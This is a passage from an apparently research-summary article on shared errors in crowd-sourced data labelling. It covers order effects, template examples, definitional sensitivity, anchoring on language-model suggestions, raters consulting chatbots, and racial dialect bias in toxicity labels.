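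The team then had seven language models label the same tweets under 12 task designs. The designs varied in whether the model answered the two questions together, saw tweets singly or in groups of six, and had to state its confidence. The standard deviation between designs was about 5.6 to 5.7 points. The comparison with people is rough, because most of these changes differ from those in the human experiment. Repeatable labels can also give false reassurance. When Reiter and colleagues repeated the same design, the median chance-corrected agreement between runs was 0.91, but between designs it fell to 0.76.

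### Tweets at the end of a batch

Results from versions D and E also hint at an order effect. Raters labelled fewer tweets offensive when that question came in the second half of the session (54.4% compared with 59.0%), and the same was true of hate speech (31.8% compared with 33.5%). Kern and colleagues suspected fatigue but had not tested for it. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) examined the order of the tweets in the same data and found that raters were less likely to flag tweets that came later in a batch.

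The effect on a dataset depends on whether raters see the tweets in the same order. Suppose the chance that a rater flags a certain kind of tweet falls steadily from 60% when it appears first to 50% when it appears fiftieth and last. If everyone sees the same order, raters will flag the last tweet 10 percentage points less often than an equally offensive first tweet. Adding more raters will not remove this error, because they all share it.

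If each rater sees the tweets in a new random order, both tweets have an average chance of 55%. Random ordering removes the unfair difference between them, apart from chance variation in where each one lands. That variation can be large with three raters per tweet, but it shrinks with more raters.

Random ordering does not remove the overall decline. The average of 55% is still five points below the rate at the start of the batch, so a tweet that a small majority of fresh raters would flag can end up just below the threshold. The average also depends on batch length, so two datasets with the same tweets and definitions could differ because one had longer sessions. The earliest labels are not necessarily the right ones. Raters might become careless as they tire, but they might also start out too strict and relax once they have seen how bad the worst tweets are.

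Shuffling the tweets makes the decline easy to measure, because those in each position are then alike on average. With a fixed order, the share could fall just because the later tweets are milder.

Raters can also be influenced by the item they rated just before. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found evidence in three datasets that raters could become more or less likely to repeat the label they had just given, and that a low-quality item could raise or lower the next item's score. A fixed order exposes all raters to the same influence because each item always follows the same neighbour, but much of the influence averages out when each rater sees the items in a different random order.

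### Worked examples that become a template

Written instructions usually include a few worked examples, which all raters see. The best evidence that people copy such examples comes from crowd workers who wrote items, mostly questions, rather than rating them. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets of such items, which test how well models understand language.

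The team found the most common word pattern in each dataset's examples and searched for it in the questions workers wrote. On average, 73% of the examples and about 61% of the collected questions followed the dominant pattern. In Quoref, a dataset about working out who or what a word refers to, about 36% of the examples asked for a name with a phrase such as "What is the name". The share was higher among the workers' questions, at 57% in the training set and 60% in the test set. In DROP, which tests reasoning with numbers, 70% of the examples and 62.5% of the questions asked how many field goals, goals, years, yards, points or touchdowns there were.

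This match does not prove that workers were copying, because a question about how long something lasted will often begin with "how long" whatever the instructions contain. To test for copying, Parmar and colleagues asked graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples. The "how long" pattern made up 68% of the duration questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. For the Quoref task, the name pattern made up 32% with examples and 8% without.

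The task therefore explains a good part of the pattern in the first case and little of it in the second. The test was small, with ten participants writing five questions per task, and the participants were not crowd workers. Still, the two differences are large and in the same direction.

The repeated patterns also affected models. When the team trained smaller models only on items that followed the pattern, they scored an average of 55.9 out of 100 on test items with the pattern and 42.2 on those without it. On DROP, the scores were 75.7 and 31.8. After training on the full datasets, the average gap shrank to four points (56.4 and 52.4), and for larger models it was 1.4 points. DROP's gap reversed, with 76.0 on items with the pattern and 78.9 on the others. DROP's large gap therefore came from the narrow training, not from the other questions being harder. The cause of the remaining gaps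 on other datasets is less clear, because items without the pattern may be harder.

A dataset full of "how long" questions covers too little of the task, but every answer in it may still be correct, so these results do not show that raters gave wrong labels. The finding applies to rating only in a limited way. Raters also see worked examples, and a few examples could give all of them the same narrow idea of a category. If every example of hate speech contains a slur, for instance, raters may overlook hateful tweets without one. This prediction is plausible given the study's results, but the study did not test it.

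### Three meanings of "linguistic bias"

Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, tested how definitions of bias affect people's ratings. They had 354 participants in the United States each read six news articles from a set of 300 and rate them for linguistic, gender, political and context bias. For each kind of bias, the team wrote three definitions that researchers might plausibly use, each in a short and a long form, and assigned them at random. Whatever the definition, participants rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they agreed that the article contained that kind of bias.

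One definition of linguistic bias covered loaded words, such as saying that police "crushed a mob" instead of dispersing a crowd. Another covered grammar that hides who is responsible, such as saying that benefits "were cut" without naming the minister who cut them. The third covered demeaning labels for people, such as "junkies". The average ratings under these definitions were 3.77, 3.40 and 2.97, so the choice of definition changed the average by up to 0.8 points.

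The effects on the other categories were smaller. Gender bias ratings averaged 2.33 when the definition covered which gender an article quotes and treats as expert, and about 2.0 when it covered stereotypes or irrelevant personal details. Political and context bias ratings differed by at most about 0.2 points between definitions.

These shifts are averages, and individual ratings varied widely around them. The choice of definition explained only 4.4% of the variation in ratings of linguistic bias and about 1% or less in the other categories. Even participants with the same definition often disagreed about the same article, with an alpha of 0.17 for linguistic bias and 0.56 for political bias. Low agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that raters' errors are independent, because a group's average can shift in one direction even when its members disagree widely about individual articles.

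Participants found all the definitions about equally clear, so confusion is unlikely to explain the differences. In every category except context bias, the definitions mattered most for articles with middling ratings. The scale may explain part of this, since ratings near 1 or 6 have less room to move, but one would also expect a definition to matter most for borderline articles.

Adding detail to a definition affected ratings much less than changing the concept did. The long form of a definition described the same concept as the short form, with more explanation and two more examples. It changed ratings detectably only for linguistic bias, where the average was 3.50 with the long form and 3.24 with the short one. Wessel and colleagues also gave the task to four language models. For linguistic bias, the largest difference between definitions was 1.1 to 1.5 points for the models, a larger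 difference than for people.

### When a shift is an error

A defender of written instructions could reply that a definition is meant to change how people label, since there would be no point in writing one if raters gave the same answers whatever it said. On this view, the participants who gave lower ratings under the "demeaning labels" definition made no mistake, because they looked for demeaning labels as instructed and found fewer of them.

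*Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues that definitions of hate speech should suit the task, and that most datasets for training classifiers need a specific definition because they need consistent labels. Röttger and colleagues found that a definition can have too little effect on raters. In their experiment, raters given only a short definition of hate speech disagreed about much the same posts as raters who gave their personal views, which suggests that the definition had not replaced those views.

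But the reply does not cover the five forms for labelling tweets. All five had the same definitions, and whether a tweet is hateful under a definition does not depend on how many screens the form has, so any difference caused by the number of screens is an error in at least one version. A company that uses the labels to moderate posts presumably wants them to reflect the posts and its policy rather than the layout of a form, even if people form such opinions only when they answer and there may be no true version.

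A change of definition can still cause errors later, when someone uses the labels. Suppose one team measures demeaning labels and another measures loaded words, and both publish their data under the name "linguistic bias". Each dataset may be accurate by its own definition, but a developer who combines them, or uses the first to find loaded words, will get labels that are wrong for the purpose. Checking the raters' work against their instructions will not reveal this error.

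It is harder to tell whether the shifts caused by worked examples and longer definitions are errors. If raters flag only tweets that resemble an example, they have applied a narrower rule than the written one, but an example can also clarify what the rule's author meant. In the media-bias study, the long definition of loaded language added that many small word choices can build up over an article. The researchers regarded this as elaborating the same concept, but a participant could fairly read it as a reason to count more articles as biased. Whether the higher ratings are errors depends on what the short definition was meant to include, which is unclear from its text.

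The distinction also affects what a dataset builder should do. Kern and colleagues suggest using several versions of a form within one project, and Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random selection of examples. Both measures turn an influence that everyone shares into one that varies between people, so voting may cancel it. Voting will cancel only part of it if most versions shift answers in the same direction. Mixing the five tweet forms equally would give 56.5% offensive and 30.0% hateful, and nobody knows whether those figures are closer to the truth than any single version's. But using several versions would at least show roughly how much the form matters.

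Mixing definitions in this way makes less sense, because they measure different things. Wessel and colleagues used three definitions of linguistic bias, and averaging the ratings from all three would give a score of about 3.4 that would not measure loaded words, hidden responsibility or demeaning labels. They recommend publishing the exact text of the definition and, when language models do the labelling, trying at least two distinct definitions and reporting how much the results differ.

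## Raters shown a language model's suggested label

Many labelling projects show raters a proposed answer, often from a language model, to accept or correct. Everyone who rates an item normally sees the same suggestion, so anchoring pulls them all towards the same answer.

Suppose raters working alone each have an 80% chance of labeling any item correctly, independently of one another. They are then shown suggestions from a model that is right on 90% of items, and each rater adopts the suggestion without thinking 40% of the time. A rater's accuracy rises to 88% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8) on items where the suggestion is right and falls to 48% (0.6 × 0.8) on items where it is wrong.

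A single rater's average accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, but the majority vote gets worse. With 25 raters, its accuracy falls from over 99.9% to about 94%, because a slight majority of raters now tends to repeat the model's mistakes. As the panel grows, the vote's accuracy approaches the model's own 90%.

### Reviewing suggestions in practice

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this pull in an experiment with 410 raters and over 7,000 annotations. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The main dataset had 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Raters could apply any of 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" for people who had influenced a speaker's health decisions. A second dataset had 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston before the 2021 mayoral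 election.

A control group worked without suggestions. Three other groups saw labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 as a list of suggested tags, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as options already highlighted in the form. The team also repeated the plain-list condition with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and on the Boston data.

Five raters labelled each excerpt. The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels for the New York data that the raters also chose, depending on how many of the five had to agree.

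| Raters who had to agree | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The raters would have chosen some of these labels anyway, so the influence of the suggestions is the difference between the columns. At the usual threshold of three raters, this difference is more than 40 percentage points. Unanimous labels were most common when the options were highlighted (38%).

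The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the speakers. Without them, the crowd applied "Basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, making it the rarest of the three personal motivations for health decisions. With GPT-4's list on screen, the crowd applied it to 19 excerpts, tying it for second place. The counts differ by 15, so, as with the forms for labelling tweets, at least one must be wrong, here by eight or more.

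Raters took longer when they were shown suggestions. They spent an average of 54 seconds per New York excerpt without them, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's and 91 seconds with Llama's. Some of the extra time may have gone to an added question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Other results on speed are mixed. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) found no real gain on a task about word meaning, while two raters in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) took about 50% longer to label emotions without a model's answers.

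Raters who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers, and most of these groups also felt they understood the task better. They did no better or worse on the questions testing their understanding, though these were easy items on which nearly everyone in an earlier group had agreed. Schroeder and colleagues say suggestions might teach new raters how to do a complex task. Raters might also feel surer simply because they have seen an answer that matches their own.

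### Scoring a model against labels it influenced

Developers often use human labels to test the model that made the suggestions. A common measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's labels that match the human labels, and recall is the share of the human labels that the model also gave.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 1, and is high only if both parts are high.

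In the invented example below, a model applies one label to 20 excerpts. The model's answers are the same in both columns, but only in the second column did the raters see them before deciding.

| | Raters worked alone | Raters saw the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts the model labelled | 20 | 20 |
| Excerpts the raters labelled | 10 | 18 |
| Excerpts both labelled | 6 | 16 |
| Precision | 30% | 80% |
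| Recall | 60% | 89% |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

The model's score more than doubles, although its answers don't change. The new labels can also put a better model at a disadvantage. Suppose a second model labels exactly the ten excerpts that the raters chose when working alone, and eight of those ten are among the 18 in the second column. The second model's F1 falls from 1.00 to 0.57, so it ranks below the model that made the suggestions.

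Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's average F1 on the New York data was 0.47 against the unassisted crowd's labels and 0.79 against labels from raters who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The largest gain was GPT-4's on "Health Education & Support", from 0.20 to 0.76. GPT-4's score on "Discussion of post-pandemic future" was already 0.81 and did not change.

A second language model may not be an independent check. When the team scored Llama against GPT-4's labels, the average F1 was 0.62, so the models agreed with each other more than either agreed with the unassisted crowd. Both models may have misread the labels in the same way, or both may have applied them better than the crowd, whose members often disagreed with each other. The experiment had no answer key, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

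### Which wrong suggestions raters catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 US raters tables from company reports, each with a claim about greenhouse gas emissions, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." Raters had to decide whether the figure was correct. Experts had already established the right values. The researchers wrote the claims by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables.

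Each rater checked ten tables. The suggestions for the first three were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether first impressions mattered. The researchers measured performance on the other seven, four of which had wrong suggestions. They also varied at random whether raters had to correct the figures they rejected, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a £0.75 bonus. Neither the accuracy of the first three suggestions nor the bonus had a clear effect.

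Requiring raters to enter the right value when they rejected a suggestion made them reject fewer. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for raters' characteristics. Where nearly all suggestions are right, accepting more of them could even improve the labels, but the remaining errors would be the model's. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those it rejects, so that nobody saves effort by accepting a suggestion.

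A week before the task, 1,230 of the raters had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more negative views caught more wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Raters who were 35 or older, or who spent longer on the task, also missed fewer errors. The attitudes were not randomly assigned, so they may reflect something else, such as general caution. But if enthusiasm for AI does make people less critical, a team of AI developers checking its own model's suggestions could miss errors for the same reason.

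How often raters caught a mistake depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of mistakes that they could spot only by understanding the task's written rules. If five raters independently had these chances of catching an error, a majority would reject a wrong digit 96% of the time but a rule violation only 18% of the time.

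The suggestion may not have caused that failure. No group worked without suggestions, so raters might have misapplied the rule anyway. On another difficult table, only 21% of raters handled it correctly even though the suggested figure was right, and most raters made the same mistake.

### Raters who consult a model unasked

A dataset builder who shows no suggestions may still receive a model's answers, because raters can use a chatbot on their own. In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. Using keystroke data and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of workers had used a language model.

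More recent figures vary widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who had both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, had pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using AI. In the standard version of the survey, they flagged four of 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%).

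Both figures are uncertain. Four out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19%. Xu and Malkin also had no independent record of who had used a model. Their method misses anyone who retyped an answer, and it could wrongly flag someone who drafted answers in another program. On Mechanical Turk, some people may have claimed to use AI while clicking at random. In addition, 40.8% of participants there had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination.

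Larger samples support the lower figure for Prolific. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from 928 participants between May and July 2025 and found that about 9% had submitted text they could not have typed. By contrast, Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third admitted using language models in some of their survey work. That figure covers all the surveys a person has taken, so it should be higher than the rate for a single survey.

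Fully automated respondents seem to be less common. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* compared ten platforms, with 5,200 respondents, and detected automated ones at rates of 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less elsewhere. Prolific's research team ran the study, according to an open letter by its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, and the company has an interest in the result.

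Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would choose to have dinner with, and the answers show how a shared source makes people's responses alike. Of the 46 participants suspected of using a model, 16 named a scientist, including six who chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 named a scientist.

The effect on a majority vote depends on the share of raters who consult a model. If raters consult a model independently of one another and all who do so copy the same answer, a share of 8% will produce a majority of copied answers in fewer than 1% of panels of five. A share of 83.7% will produce one in about 97% of panels.

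These rates come from written answers and may not apply to tasks where raters only click a label. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) points out that programs for detecting machine-written text are of little use for such tasks, because a click has no writing style. It proposes scoring raters by how much they still agree with each other after accounting for a model's answers.

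Even with written answers, researchers may look for the wrong signs of language-model use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 44 of 100 researchers with experience of collecting text from crowds had noticed such use. Nearly two thirds of those 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. But the participants Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant.

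### When suggestions improve the labels

The case for suggestions is strong where the model is better than the rater. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), Mikulová, Straka and colleagues had people mark the grammatical structure of sentences with and without suggestions from an accurate parser. The suggestions made the work faster and more consistent without lowering its quality. Models can also detect details that people miss. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labels for speakers' attributes, a model found a remark about vegetarian food that the original raters had overlooked.

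Suggestions could also remove an error that raters share. In world B, raters were right 10% of the time on the misleading items. If a model got those items right and raters adopted its suggestion half the time, their accuracy would rise to 55% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), and a majority vote of enough raters would usually be right.

Showing raters a model's suggested labels works only if the model and the raters are misled by different things, or if the model's mistakes are easy to spot. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who saw suggestions were more accurate and agreed more often. Because of single words, the model often mistook unrelated tweets, such as one about a supermodel who wore a protective suit on a trip, for comments on the pandemic. The students corrected many of these errors. They would have had more trouble with mistakes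 that also seemed plausible to them.

To find out whether suggestions help, researchers need both an unassisted group and an answer key. Schroeder and colleagues lacked an answer key, and Beck and colleagues lacked an unassisted group. A fuller test would randomly assign raters to label the same items with or without suggestions, then compare their labels with those of experts who had not seen the suggestions. It would measure the accuracy of majority votes and of individual raters, since one can fall while the other rises. It would also need to report acceptance rates separately for right and wrong suggestions. That requires many items, because a model that is right 95% of the time makes only ten mistakes on 200 items.

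Some projects try to keep the benefit of model suggestions while limiting anchoring. In *WhoSaidIt*, raters saw the model's answer only after recording their own. In *SciPaths* (2026), raters traced the earlier work behind scientific discoveries, writing a draft before consulting a model. In a small pilot, pairs of raters agreed about equally often with and without a model's help, though agreement does not show whether their answers were right.

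If a rater's first answer is recorded before the suggestion for that item appears, that suggestion cannot have influenced it, but earlier suggestions may have. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) found that after suggestions stopped, their influence faded in one field but persisted in the other.

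## Toxicity ratings of African American English

Raters can share an error for reasons other than the form, for example because few of them know how the people they are judging speak. African American English (AAE) is a group of dialects of US English. It is common among Black Americans, though many rarely or never use it and some people of other races do. It has its own grammar. In typical tweets, "if u grown" leaves out "are", "the enemy always try" has no "-s" on the verb, and "they be" before another verb describes something people do regularly.

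Some ordinary phrases in AAE sound like insults to outsiders. "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday", and many speakers use a form of the n-word ending in "-a" as a friendly form of address. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, entered such phrases into Perspective API, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, Alphabet. It scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. The detector was trained on labels from crowd workers who saw the text but no information about its author.

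### Dialect and labels in two collections of tweets

Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that crowds had labelled. In the first, from 2017, at least three raters labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. Kern and colleagues later drew their tweets from this collection. The second, from 2018, has about 100,000 tweets, and five raters labelled each one as hateful, abusive, spam or normal.

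Neither collection records the tweet authors' dialects, so the team estimated them with a detector that other researchers published in 2016. Those researchers trained it on about 60 million tweets with known locations, matching the tweets' words to the racial make-up of neighbourhoods in US census data. For each tweet, the detector estimates the probability that the language is AAE and the probability that it is typical of white users.

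The probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the 2017 collection and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the 2018 collection. Its correlations with the labels for harmless tweets were −0.41 and −0.31. The correlations with hate speech were much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14, so raters mostly seem to have taken the dialect as rude rather than hateful. The 0.14 correlation came largely from one word, since it fell to 0.05 when the team excluded tweets with the n-word ending in "-a". Almost all the other correlations persisted whichever single word the team excluded.

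These correlations don't show that the labels are wrong, because both collections include tweets found by searching for words from a list of hate-speech terms, and those searches may have found more abusive tweets in one dialect than in the other. When Sap and colleagues scored tweets with Perspective API, the correlation between toxicity and AAE was 0.45 in the 2018 collection but only 0.06 in a random sample of ordinary tweets.

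### False alarms in models trained on the labels

The team then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets it had not seen. The 2017 classifier labelled as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that raters had not, compared with 9.0% for tweets in language typical of white users. The 2018 classifier wrongly labelled 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of tweets in white users' language. Among tweets that raters had flagged, it wrongly labelled 30.5% of those in white users' language as normal, compared with 4.2% of those in AAE.

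Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) rebuilt these classifiers in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* and got somewhat lower false-alarm rates for AAE, 38.3% and 20.9%. They also found that raters had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the 2017 test set as toxic. Only 49 were labelled harmless and could produce a false alarm, so the 2017 rates are imprecise, though still far above 9%.

The false-alarm rates also exclude errors shared by the raters and the classifier. If raters wrongly labelled a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier did too, the classifier's answer counts as correct. Xia and colleagues point out that the true rates could therefore be higher than the measured rates.

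Sap and colleagues applied the classifiers to 56 million ordinary tweets. The 2017 classifier gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white users' language. The 2018 classifier's averages for "abusive" were 24.6% and 11.4%. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so the comparison relies on the assumption that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other. The team states this assumption but did not test it.

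Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) made a similar comparison in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, using five collections of tweets. The raters included crowd workers, researchers, and feminist and anti-racism activists. The team trained a simple word-based classifier on each collection and ran it on tweets from users whose language the 2016 detector had identified as mostly AAE or mostly typical of white users.

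| Collection and its raters | Label | AAE users | Users of white-typical language | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| 2016, activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| 2017, crowd workers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| 2017, researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| 2018, crowd workers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The gap appears in all five collections, so it does not depend on one set of instructions or one crowd. The activists' labels gave a ratio of 2.0, which led Davidson and colleagues to suggest that expert raters may be prone to similar biases. But the activists labelled tweets from the same pool as the 2016 researchers, whose way of selecting tweets could have produced part of both gaps. Raters' backgrounds may also matter, since 48% of the workers who labelled the 2018 collection were in Venezuela, and Davidson and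 colleagues question whether they all knew enough English for the task.

### Raters who knew the dialect or the author's race

A gap in ratings between dialects could come from the raters or from the tweets. Sap and colleagues separated these explanations by showing the same tweets to three groups of workers on Mechanical Turk. The 110 workers in the control group saw each tweet alone. The 143 in the second group also saw the detector's estimate of its dialect, and the 81 in the third saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. About three quarters of the workers were white. The team used 1,351 tweets from the 2017 and 2018 collections and gathered five answers per tweet in each condition.

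Workers answered yes, maybe or no when asked whether a tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone. The table shows how often they answered yes for tweets in African American English.

| Question | Tweet alone | With likely dialect | With author's likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered workers' ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone. Only the information about race significantly affected their ratings of whether it offended them personally.

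The experiment had no gold labels, but as with the five forms for labelling tweets, comparing the groups still shows that there was an error. The control group and the group told about race judged the same tweets, and their results differed by 12.4 percentage points, so at least one group must be off by 6.2 points or more.

Sap and colleagues think the control group made the error, because a word's offensiveness depends on who says it and those workers lacked that information. This argument is persuasive for a greeting between friends that contains the n-word ending in "-a", but less so for the question workers answered, which was whether a tweet could offend "anyone". Taken literally, the answer is yes if even one reader would object, and a reader who objects to all swearing would do so whatever the author's race. On that reading, the control group's higher figure might be closer to the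 truth.

The question about workers' own feelings avoids this problem but raises another. A worker who reports feeling offended is not mistaken about that feeling, but the answer becomes an error when a developer uses it to label the tweet itself as offensive. The fall from 26.9% to 18.0% suggests that some of these reactions depended on not knowing who was speaking.

### Information or instruction?

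Besides information about the author, the two informed groups received instructions stating that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and that the n-word ending in "-a" and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE or among Black people. The worked examples for the race condition included tweets by Black authors with both features, marked as not toxic. Workers may therefore have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Sap and colleagues mention that a wish not to seem prejudiced could have affected the answers.

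The treatment was partly a change of definition, like those in the media-bias study. This makes it weaker evidence of what raters do when they learn an author's dialect. It matters less for testing a remedy, because a dataset builder who knows that outsiders misread certain words has good reason to tell them. A fourth group that read the note about words but saw no dialect or race beside the tweets would have separated the effect of the note from that of the labels. Showing some workers a false dialect label would have been another useful check. If ratings fell just as much, workers would have been responding to the label rather than using it to understand the tweet.

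Sap and colleagues used different workers in each condition but do not report assigning them at random. With only 81 to 143 workers per condition, differences between the workers could explain some of the gap.

The results also don't show whether informed workers became better at telling harmless tweets from abusive ones. The published shares combine all the AAE tweets in the sample, which the team chose from different toxicity categories. The same fall would appear whether workers had learned to recognise a friendly greeting or had become more lenient towards everything by a Black author.

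Information about speakers can help raters recognise harmless uses of words that seem offensive, but it can also trigger prejudice and lead them to flag more, a risk that *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) raises in discussing comments about sexual orientation. In the experiment with tweets, whose instructions encouraged leniency, such information did not increase flagging on average.

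The experiment supports the claim that some of the labels on AAE tweets are wrong, but not that all of them are, since informed raters still said that 30% to 33% of the AAE tweets could offend someone. Later researchers have sometimes drawn too strong a conclusion from this result. Xia and colleagues, for example, write that AAE comments labelled abusive "are assumed to be incorrectly labelled", reasoning that informed raters do not mark them as abusive.

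### Dialect, swearing and topic

The 2016 detector identifies AAE by its words, and raters may flag tweets because of the same words. If so, dialect and toxicity labels would be correlated even among raters who ignored dialect and just disliked swearing.

Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, analysed about 75,000 tweets from the 2018 collection. They used a statistical method that groups words into topics based on which words appear together, and chose a model with 30 topics. Two topics were especially common in tweets labelled abusive or hateful. One consisted mostly of casual swearing and was strongly linked to AAE. The model predicted that this topic would make up more than half the content of a tweet with an 80% probability of being AAE. The other topic mixed angry outbursts, personal attacks and pornography,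 and was less common in AAE.

One tweet typical of the casual swearing topic complained about "ole dusty ass mississippi". Davidson and Bhattacharya say it isn't clear that this tweet or their other examples were meant to be abusive. Their results suggest that much of the gap between dialects may come from raters flagging casual swearing. That could still be a shared error, but telling raters about the dialect might not be the best remedy. Telling them not to count swearing as abuse unless it attacks someone would address the cause more directly and also protect other people who swear.

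Davidson and colleagues tried to account for vocabulary by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. The n-word ending in "-a" was about fifteen times as common in the AAE users' tweets as in the others. Most of the gaps shrank among tweets containing this word. The harassment classifier, for example, flagged 8.5% of such tweets by AAE users and 7.8% of those by other users.

This test could hardly detect a gap for the two crowd-labelled collections, because the classifiers put about 99% or more of the tweets with the word into one of the two negative categories, whoever had written them. The remaining differences were in which category they chose. For the 2017 collection, the classifier called 64.5% of the tweets in white-typical language hate speech, compared with 57.8% of the AAE users' tweets, and labelled most of the rest offensive.

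Sap and colleagues better addressed the worry about the detector by running their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their own race in a survey, which avoided the need to infer dialect. The average predicted probability that a tweet was offensive was 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors, a ratio of about 1.5. For "abusive", the averages were 10.8% and 7.4%. These ratios are smaller than those for inferred dialect, as expected if many African American authors write most of their tweets in other varieties of English, or if the detector exaggerated the gap. Differences in swearing or topic could still contribute to the gap.

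*Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets* (Kim, 2020) also found a gap in the 2018 collection, with African American tweets up to 3.7 times as likely to be labeled "abusive". The gap remained after adjusting for users' political party. But the study again inferred race and party from the tweets and used the same labels as earlier studies, so it is only a partial replication.

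### Which raters find which posts toxic

Unlike the studies above, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured what individual raters believed, in two studies of people in the United States. In one, 641 raters scored how offensive and how racist they found each of the same 15 posts: five in AAE, five that expressed prejudice against Black people and five that contained swearing. No post belonged to more than one category, so the AAE posts tested reactions to the dialect largely without the swearing that complicates the Twitter collections.

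They also completed seven attitude scales. The scale for racist beliefs measured denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities. The others covered empathy, altruism, traditional values, support for free speech even when it is offensive, belief that hate speech causes harm, and the view that English has one correct form. The table gives correlations between raters' attitudes or politics and how racist they found the posts.

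| Attitude or politics | Anti-Black posts | AAE posts |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 |
| Belief that hate speech causes harm | 0.53 | Not significant |
| Support for offensive free speech | −0.47 | Not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) |
| Altruism | 0.44 | Not significant |
| Empathy | 0.29 | Not significant |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | Not significant |
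| Belief in one correct English | −0.17 | Not significant |

Raters with stronger racist beliefs saw less racism in anti-Black posts and slightly more in AAE posts. Based on the squared correlations, racist beliefs account for about 33% of the variation between raters for anti-Black posts but less than 1% for AAE posts. None of the attitudes was significantly related to how offensive raters found the AAE posts.

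The other study resembled an ordinary labelling project, with 173 raters and 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters rated each post. This time, AAE posts could contain swearing and reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group now also use among themselves. Conservative raters rated AAE posts as more offensive (model coefficient 0.14) and more racist (0.21). Raters with more traditional values also rated them as more offensive (0.14). The largest effect was for posts containing the n-word ending in "-a", which conservatives rated as more racist (0.47). Sap and colleagues suggest that some raters may regard any mention of race as racist.

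### How the pool of raters changes the labels

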